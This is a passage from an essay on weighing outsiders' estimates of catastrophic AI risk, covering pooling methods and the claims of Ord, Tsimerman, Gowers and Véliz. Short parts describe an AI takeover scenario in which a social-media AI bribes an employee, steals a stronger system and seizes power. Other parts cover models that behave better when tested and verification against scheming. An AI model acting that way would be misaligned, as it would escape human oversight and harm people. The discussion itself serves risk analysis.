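| Employees of AI companies | Salaries and shares | Down, to avoid regulation, or up, because a dangerous product sounds powerful |
| AI safety researchers | Grants and jobs | Up |
| Authors with a book to sell | Sales, speaking fees and reputation | Towards the book's conclusion |
| Researchers from other fields | Attention, and the standing of their own field | Either way |

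Interests can distort sincere opinions as well as tempt people to lie. Goldman adds that a whole field can share a bias. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money and recognition may get used to overstating their evidence, and an outsider will struggle to notice because everyone they consult does the same. This could be true of AI safety research or, equally, of a field that competes with it for public attention, such as climate science.

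On balance, outsiders have a small advantage in independence, and the assessor should check that it applies to the person in question. A tenured historian with no technology shares loses nothing if governments restrict AI companies. But a striking number about AI may bring that historian more attention than thirty years of archive work did, and they may find it hard to retract after giving it on television. Attachment to a field can also bias people without their noticing. An economist may like a conclusion in which markets adapt, and a mathematician may be impressed by any machine that can do mathematics.

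A speaker's known interest should change how much weight their statement gets. Suppose an employee would publicly call a system safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it were dangerous, and would otherwise call it dangerous. A statement that the system is safe has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, in favour of safety. A statement that it is dangerous has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 in favour of danger, because the employee had a reason not to say it. This adjustment works only if the assessor knows which answer the interest favours, and with AI companies that is often unclear.

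### Choosing a weight

The assessor now has to turn all this into a weight. Cooke's method sets weights from test questions, but few outside researchers have answered any. There is still a formula that helps with rough judgements. Diebold and colleagues give the general rule for weights that make the combined error as small as possible on average. For a reader and one outsider, the outsider's weight is

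*w* = (*a*² − *rab*) / (*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*)

where *a* is the typical size of the reader's error, *b* is the typical size of the outsider's, and *r* is the correlation between them. If the outsider's errors are twice as large as the reader's and independent of them, the weight is 1 / (1 + 4), or one fifth. With a correlation of 0.25 it falls to one eighth, and with a correlation of 0.5 it falls to zero. An outsider who is less accurate than the reader and learned everything from the same sources can therefore deserve no weight at all, while an equally inaccurate one with different sources is worth listening to.

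### Combining the numbers

Take a reader who puts the chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2050 at 2%, and a historian who gives 20% for the same event and date. The reader gives the historian a weight of one fifth. The weighted average of their probabilities is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

The reader could instead average their log odds, the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*):

0.8 × ln(0.02 / 0.98) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ −3.39

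This corresponds to odds of about 0.034, or a probability of 3.3%. (If the outsider were the physicist, whose 20% assumes rapid AI progress, the figure to use would be the unconditional 7.4%. The results would then be 3.1% and 2.6%.)

The median is useful only with at least three estimates. The table shows the results of all three methods for five people's equally weighted estimates, and how those results change when one person gives a more extreme estimate.

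| Estimates | Median | Average | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 25% | 3% | 7.1% | 3.3% |
| The 25% becomes 90% | 3% | 20.1% | 6.1% |
| The 0.4% becomes one in a billion | 3% | 7.0% | 0.16% |

The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outliers are, so careless or attention-seeking answers have little effect on it. The same is true of an outlying estimate from someone who knows something the others don't.

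Averaging the probabilities is exactly right if one person's estimate is correct and each estimate is weighted by its chance of being the correct one. It also suits decisions, because expected losses rise in proportion to the probability. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends this method for cases such as two experts who estimate 1% and 10%, where averaging the probabilities gives 5.5% and averaging the log odds gives 3.2%. However, a single high estimate can dominate the result.

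When log odds are averaged, a very small probability can change the result a lot, which is sensible if the person who says one in a billion has good evidence. The result is also the same whether people combine their estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose the reader and the historian both learn something with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of catastrophe. Averaging log odds gives 9.2% in either order. The plain average gives 15.1% if they combine first and 13.2% if they update first, unless the reader also raises the historian's weight.

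Averaging log odds handles tiny numbers badly, though, which is a serious drawback for AI risk. Changing the format of a question once made college graduates' estimates of extinction by AI 600,000 times smaller. An average of log odds would treat the smaller figures as if they rested on overwhelming evidence, and a single answer of zero would make the whole group's estimate zero.

Results on ordinary forecasting questions are mixed. *How and When to Listen to the Crowd* reports that the plain average beat the alternatives, but a method based on odds did better when the best experts could be identified beforehand. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, averaging log odds gave a Brier score of 0.116, slightly better than the plain average's 0.122. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved both scores by more than the gap between them.

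These questions had far fewer tiny probabilities than AI risk does, so they can't settle which method to use here. The plain average seems better when people disagree because they have conflicting views of how the world works, as the worried experts and sceptics in the adversarial collaboration did. The log-odds method suits careful forecasters who each have some of the evidence. When the two results would lead to different decisions, the assessor should report both.

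### When a small weight still matters

Suppose a safeguard would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and its cost is equivalent to a 0.4% chance of the catastrophe. The safeguard is worth having if the risk is above 4%, so the reader would reject it at 2% or 3.3% but accept it at 5.6%. An opinion given a weight of only one fifth can therefore change the decision, depending on how the reader combines the numbers.

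The effect is greater when the reader starts with a very low estimate. Someone at 0.01% who gives a 1% weight to an outsider's 20% moves to about 0.21%, 21 times the original estimate. Averaging the log odds instead would hardly change it. If there really is a 1% chance that the outsider is right, the plain average is the one to act on, and a cheap precaution that made no sense before may now be worthwhile. It may also be worth spending a week checking the outsider's argument before paying for anything expensive.

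This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone can demand action by naming a large enough number. Readers can protect themselves by giving almost no weight to people who offer no reasons, and by applying the same standard to warnings about the precaution itself. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, believe that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader who acts on a small chance that the historian is right also has to allow for the chance that Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

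## The procedure applied to four researchers' claims

Toby Ord, Jacob Tsimerman, Timothy Gowers and Carissa Véliz all made their names in philosophy or mathematics and have made public claims about AI risk. Only Ord is known for a numerical estimate, so an assessor first has to identify which claims to weigh for the other three. The suggested weights are judgements, and a reader who disputes one can see which step of the procedure it came from.

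### Toby Ord's one in ten

Toby Ord is an Oxford philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity. His book *The Precipice* (2020) estimates the probability that each of the main threats to humanity will cause an existential catastrophe in the following hundred years. Ord put AI that doesn't share human goals at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. His total for all threats was 1 in 6.

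In the book, Ord answers most of the questions an assessor would ask about the number. The event is an existential catastrophe, which for Ord includes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent tyranny. The estimate covers the period to about 2120. He doesn't assume rapid progress, and he allows for the precautions he expects people to take. If nobody did more than they were doing in 2020, he suggested, the total existential risk from all causes would be 1 in 3. He also warned that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, so his 10% for AI means something between 3% and 30%.

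In interviews about the book, Ord explained the 10% as the product of two guesses. He gave a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20% chance that they would then lose control of their future:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

For the first guess, Ord relied on a survey of AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. The same survey also had a question about every occupation, and there the 50% date was 2138, after Ord's deadline, so he could have used the survey to defend a lower figure. Estimates have since risen. In the 2023 collaboration between worried experts and sceptics, both sides gave about a 90% chance of something similar by 2100. Replacing 50% with 90% would raise Ord's estimate to 18%.

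The 20% is Ord's own estimate, and his training covers only part of it. He studied computer science and then philosophy, and he is well qualified to judge whether a future without human control would be a catastrophe. Judging whether AI systems would take control depends more on knowledge of machine learning, security and politics. By 2020 he had relevant experience from years at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Nick Bostrom and others studied these questions full-time. But he had learned about the risk from some of the same people as everyone else in the field, which makes his estimate less independent of theirs.

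His number is unremarkable beside the survey of AI authors, where 41% of those asked about the next 100 years gave 10% or more.

In a 2024 lecture, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said he thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. On AI he described changes in both directions. Developers had moved from agents trained to win games to language models that learn from human writing, which he found somewhat reassuring, and politicians had started to take the danger seriously. But the companies had begun to race one another. If the first guess is now 90%, the second would have to fall from 20% to about 11% for the product to stay at 10%. Anyone who quotes "one in ten" today should add that it dates from 2020.

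In a series of blog posts called *Exaggerating the Risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that Ord and other writers on existential risk publish high figures with too little evidence. Climate change is one of his examples. Ord put the risk at 1 in 1,000, but the researcher John Halstead, in a much longer study, estimated something nearer 1 in 100,000. If Halstead is right, that is a reason to trust Ord's other figures a little less, but not a strong one, because estimates of very small probabilities are unstable and an error at 1 in 1,000 doesn't imply a similar error at 1 in 10.

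Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) attacks what people infer from a high estimate. Suppose every century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of ending in catastrophe. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

and cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds exactly *fv*, whatever *r* is. Removing a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 1 in 6 or 1 in 1,000, because a higher risk in later centuries leaves less of a future to save. To argue that a high risk makes the work more urgent, Ord needs a further forecast, that the danger will fall sharply once humanity gets through the present period. He does believe this, but the 10% gives it no support. Thorstad's calculation, for its part, gives no reason to think the 10% is wrong.

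Ord probably deserves about as much weight as any one well-informed specialist. A reader who starts at 3% for the same event and gives Ord a weight of one fifth would move to 4.4%. Someone who got the 3% from reading Bostrom and other colleagues of Ord should move less.

### Jacob Tsimerman's taxonomy

Tsimerman, a professor at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal in July 2026. A year earlier, he and Andrew Critch wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), which sorts the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans. Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley and an old friend of Tsimerman's from maths camp.

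The sorting begins by asking whether anyone meant to kill. If somebody did, the next step is to ask who. The paper gives an example for each answer:

| Who means to kill | What happens in the example |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and take over the economy and politics. Solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve |
| States | Countries program fleets of drones to answer any border violation, and the responses escalate into a world war |
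| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a deadly pathogen, having kept the vaccine for its staff |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse a worldwide attack in realistic simulations until they have solved every problem |
| AI systems | A social media AI bribes an employee to steal a more capable system. Together they seize power, and later use people as raw material |

A scenario that fits two categories goes in the earlier one. Intending to kill some people counts as intent even if nobody wanted everyone to die, so the drone war isn't in the first row.

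The paper gives no probability. Critch and Tsimerman claim that such events are possible and that any such event belongs to at least one of the five categories. A mathematician is well qualified to make the second claim, but it follows from how the categories are defined, so it would be true even if the risk were one in a trillion. A headline that puts "Fields medallist" next to "human extinction" can easily make the claim sound like a forecast.

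The stories are a response to people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. They don't show that it is likely, and each added detail makes a story less likely. The starvation story requires at least seven developments, from language models handling business letters to the abandonment of agriculture. If each had an even chance of following the ones before it, the chance of all seven would be 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. The chance of AI killing everyone by accident could be far higher, since it includes every way that could happen.

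Readers can still use the taxonomy to organise their own estimates. Once each event is assigned to only one category, the probabilities can be added, so someone who gives each of the five categories 1% should put the total at 5%. That total would leave out some of what other authors call doom, because the paper excludes extinction through falling birth rates, and a permanent loss of power in which nobody dies isn't an omnicide. Carlsmith's six premises, by comparison, mostly concern the last row of the table.

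Some of the stories have dates. In one, AI companies automate most of their own research in 2025, which didn't happen. Since the paper presents the stories as possibilities, whether a date turns out right or wrong should count for little in judging its authors.

Tsimerman's one checkable forecast, made to Quanta Magazine for *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), is that AI will be better than mathematicians at doing mathematics within two years. He knows this subject as well as anyone. Hemmadi's *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model had settled a geometry problem he had tried to solve. The forecast can be checked in July 2028, if people can agree on what counts as doing mathematics. For *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter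 at Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 mathematicians. Many expected AI to keep helping them rather than replace them, and some argued that solving open problems is only part of the subject. AI's results since July favour Tsimerman on problem-solving. If the forecast comes true, readers should trust him more about how fast AI improves, but hardly more about whether it will kill anyone.

Gowers's decision to leave mathematics when he was at the very top of the field doesn't show that he thinks the danger from AI is enormous. He reports that he also left because he saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed. He had already stopped taking graduate students because the career they were training for might not exist. Someone who expects machines to take over their profession has good reason to leave it even if they put the risk of extinction at 1%.

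### Lionel Messi as a project manager

When Tsimerman announced that he would work on AI safety at OpenAI, the machine learning professor Luca Ambrogioni wrote on X that it was "like hiring Lionel Messi as project manager", according to the Canadian technology site BetaKit. His joke raises a fair doubt about whether Tsimerman's skill will transfer. Tsimerman is brilliant at solving precisely stated problems, but that may not help much if keeping AI safe is mostly a matter of running experiments, persuading colleagues and writing rules.

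The best reply is that some safety work is mathematics. Tsimerman (2026) argues in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* that mathematics is critical to understanding a technology rigorously. According to a profile in the Israeli newspaper Globes, *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026), he wants to use the formal language of mathematics and its methods of verification to understand how AI systems make decisions and to prove that they aren't scheming.

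Formal verification means proving that a system has some property in every possible case, whereas ordinary testing covers only the cases somebody tried. Even if a model passes a million tests without breaking a rule, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in a million (the usual 95% confidence limit). At a billion actions a day, it could break the rule about 3,000 times daily. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave better when it detects a test.

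Tsimerman thinks current practice is weaker still. In his description, developers ask a model to be good, check whether it is, and more or less leave it there if it behaves for long enough. Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026), a Hungarian account of his interview with New Scientist, says he would prefer controlled tests in which a model cannot take certain actions until some condition holds. The rule for an action *a* and a condition *c* might be:

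for every time *t*, if the system does *a* at time *t*, then *c* already held at time *t*

Suppose *a* is transferring money and *c* is a manager's approval. A proof of the rule would show that no transfer can happen without approval, however clever the model is, as long as the real system matches the one in the proof. It wouldn't show that the model hadn't deceived the manager, or that money was the right thing to guard. Choosing *a* and *c* takes knowledge of security and people. Tsimerman says that all this is much easier to say than to do.

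He isn't a verification specialist, either. Proving things about software is a branch of computer science that a number theorist would have to learn. His record suggests he could. He took a concept from mathematical logic into geometry, and in 2018 he and two colleagues used it to prove a conjecture from the 1970s. He told Quanta Magazine that the best thing a researcher can do is learn a technique in one area and bring it to another where it would be useful but nobody uses it yet. His former supervisor, Peter Sarnak, says he can learn anything.

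Few outsiders have such good evidence that their skills carry over. But all his moves so far have been between areas of mathematics, where other mathematicians can check whether a proof is right. The Messi comparison seems unfair when applied to his plans for a theory of AI safety, but it is fairer when applied to his views on policy, such as his proposal that governments and international bodies should examine every model before its release.

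### When an outsider becomes an insider

Hemmadi reported in September that Tsimerman had taken leave from Toronto to work at OpenAI, but Jackson says in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, an interview in a German newspaper, that Tsimerman founded an institute instead of taking the job. The Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which he set up with Critch, has $10 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, starting in January 2027. One of its aims is to quantify the risks, so Tsimerman may yet provide the probability missing from the taxonomy.

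It is more useful to judge whether someone is an outsider by their experience with a particular question than by the field where they made their name, since a Fields medallist could otherwise remain an outsider for life. The test is whether they have worked on the question long enough for results to have corrected their mistakes, and whether specialists now rely on their work. By that test, Tsimerman is already an insider on how good AI is at mathematics. In December 2026 he is still a newcomer to the question of how AI models behave. A few years at MAISI could change that, but even ten years there wouldn't teach him how governments respond to accidents.

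MAISI's approach to publishing will affect how quickly Tsimerman learns. The institute will bypass peer review when necessary and publish lecture notes and blog posts instead, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. The hurry is understandable, because Tsimerman sees the work as a race against AI's progress. But peer review is one way for specialists to catch a newcomer's mistakes, and without it, readers who can't follow the mathematics will have one less sign of whether it is sound.

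He will also lose some independence as he gains knowledge. Unlike a professor of number theory, an institute that depends on safety grants has an interest in the danger being serious. Even the taxonomy wasn't his alone. In 2023, Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had published a classification of AI risks that also distinguished them by whether anyone intended the harm.

The medal, like any prize from another field, hardly affects how much to trust him on AI risk. His forecasts of AI's mathematical ability deserve a lot of weight, and his ideas about what theory could contribute deserve a fair amount. So far, his views on the likelihood of extinction deserve about as much weight as those of any other intelligent person who has read widely on the subject.

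### Timothy Gowers's essay

Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, joined MAISI's advisory panel because he didn't know how worried to be. His October 2026 essay is for people who are unsure, as he was until recently. He says emphatically that he isn't trying to persuade anyone of a particular view of the risk. His main claim is that the first objections most people think of already have answers, and that anyone who dismisses the danger needs a reply to those answers.

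He pictures a debate as a stack of layers, with first thoughts at the bottom, the usual rejoinders above them, replies to the rejoinders above those, and so on. His own main argument in January 2025 was that AI would have to want to kill people, and that it isn't clear AI has wants. A worried researcher and a sceptic might continue from there:

| Layer | Argument |
|---|---|
| 1 | AI has no wants, so it can't want to kill anyone |
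| 2 | A system trained to reach goals will act as if it wanted whatever helps it reach them, whether or not it feels anything |
| 3 | Training may produce a bundle of narrow habits, with no general drive to reach goals |
| 4 | Companies earn more from systems that pursue long tasks without help, so they will train that drive into them |

A mathematician's training plausibly helps with sorting arguments like these, but it is less useful for deciding whether layer 3 or layer 4 is true, because that depends on how companies train and sell AI.

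The essay compares people who stop at layer 1 with climate deniers who repeat points that anyone could find refuted in two seconds. This is a little harsh on AI sceptics, because rebuttals about the climate usually rest on measurements, while the rebuttal in layer 2 is another argument. Competent philosophers dispute versions of that argument, so a sceptic who knows it and isn't convinced may be right.

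Gowers writes in the essay that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is correct if the probability falls by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%, since a thousandth of the world's population is about 8.2 million. If it falls by a thousandth of its starting value, for example from 10% to 9.99%, the expected number is about 820,000. The larger figure also assumes that the risk starts at 0.1% or more, which some sceptics would deny.

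Gowers is unusually open about where his ideas came from. He had planned to build the essay around Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy, but at a conference dinner a mathematician who had turned to AI safety gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He finished it within 24 hours, and his essay became mainly a reaction to the book, repeating many of its arguments. He makes no claim to originality and says he can't easily separate his own thoughts from what he has read. A reader who already knows the book should therefore count his concern as only a small addition to Soares and Yudkowsky's.

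His agreement is some evidence, because he came to it reluctantly. He had avoided reading about the risk for fear that it would give him moral responsibilities he didn't want, much as he had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* in case it turned him into a vegetarian. Not wanting those responsibilities would have pushed him towards complacency, but he took the problem more seriously anyway. His agreement would be stronger evidence if the book that most influenced the essay had been by a sceptic.

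Gowers's history also illustrates how little a prize reveals about knowledge of another field. In January 2025, when he had held a Fields Medal for 26 years, he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that has never been released. Gowers thinks this is probably because he offered little more than beginners' arguments, which didn't interest Yudkowsky. His essay gives no probability to average with other estimates, so it is most useful as a list of rejoinders to look for when judging other people's arguments.

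### Carissa Véliz on predictions

Carissa Véliz teaches philosophy at Oxford's institute for AI ethics and wrote *Prophecy*, a book on prediction. Two of her claims seem to conflict. She thinks the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk are probably closer to the truth. But she also thinks that predictions vary so widely because "we are clueless", which suggests to her that we can learn little about the world from them.

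Some of the variation comes from the questions. The Irish Times sets a 2023 estimate by nine expert forecasters, who gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200, beside the superforecasters' 2.1% chance that one would kill at least a tenth. The second figure is for the end of this century. At a constant rate, 30.5% over the 177 years to 2200 works out at

1 − 0.695^(77/177) ≈ 15%

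by 2100. That halves the gap between the estimates from about fifteenfold to sevenfold. The nine forecasters were also predicting a worse event, though, so on a matching question they would presumably have given more than 15%. The disagreement is real, even if the raw figures are a poor measure of it.

Whether Véliz's two claims are consistent depends on how little she thinks people know. If forecasts contained no information and nobody had any other evidence, she would have no grounds for ranking one above another. But people can know very little and still know enough to rank them. If the 2.1% and the 30.5% had been answers to the same question, the right figure would be closer to 2.1% whenever it was below 16.3%, or below 8% if closeness is measured by ratio. So to favor the 2.1%, she would need to believe only that the right figure is probably below 8%.

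Even a nearly clueless person might believe that. Take someone who thinks the right figure could be anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2, and considers every tenfold step in that range equally plausible. The chance that it is below 8% is

ln(0.08 / 0.00001) / ln(0.5 / 0.00001) ≈ 83%

and this person can sensibly say that the superforecasters are probably closer. Véliz's claims are therefore consistent, provided that "clueless" means knowing little, not knowing nothing.

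They are much less reassuring than they sound. The person in the example has to act on the average of all those possible figures, which is

(0.5 − 0.00001) / ln(0.5 / 0.00001) ≈ 4.6%

That is more than twice the estimate they said was probably closer, because the few high possibilities raise the average. The result depends a lot on the upper limit of the range. If the range stopped at 10%, the average would be about 1.1%. Ignorance is a poor reason for thinking a risk is small, so Véliz would need positive evidence to be confident that it is. The superforecasters' record on AI is mixed, since they underestimated its progress in 2022 by even more than the experts did.

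Her other remarks are closer to her own field. She told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, influenced by what people desire. She added that some firms may be using talk of doom partly as marketing, and that the people deciding how to build AI don't carry most of the risk, as with bankers before the 2008 crisis. Those are good reasons to check a forecaster's interests, but the point about desire applies to sceptics too. A person who dislikes technology companies may want the danger to be hype, and an author with a book about the failures of prediction has a reason to emphasise those failures.

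Véliz also believes that the attention and panic around these forecasts increase the risk, because frightened people may hand power to anyone who promises safety. She could be right, but this is a prediction about politics and needs evidence just as the forecasts do. A reassuring forecast can also do harm if it leads a government to skip a precaution that it turns out to need.

A reader who has already counted the superforecasters' low estimate shouldn't count her preference for it as a second one. Her preference would be further evidence if she had found a fault in the higher estimates that the reader had missed. Her warnings about motives and power deserve more weight than her choice between two groups of forecasters.

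| Researcher | What the claim amounts to | Step that mattered most | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | About 10%, give or take a factor of three, for an AI catastrophe by 2120 | Dividing the question, because the estimate depends on a 20% guess that his training only partly covers | That of one informed specialist, less for readers who share his sources |
| Tsimerman | AI could kill everyone in five kinds of ways, with no probability given | Establishing the exact claim, because a list of possibilities is easily mistaken for a forecast | A lot on AI's mathematical ability, some on safety theory, little extra on extinction |
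| Gowers | Common reasons for dismissing the risk already have answers | Checking independence, because he took many of his arguments from one book | No number to weigh, but a useful list of rejoinders |
| Véliz | Low estimates are probably closer, though all of them say little | Testing the reasoning, because the two claims fit only if "clueless" means knowing little | Almost none as a separate estimate, more on motives and power |
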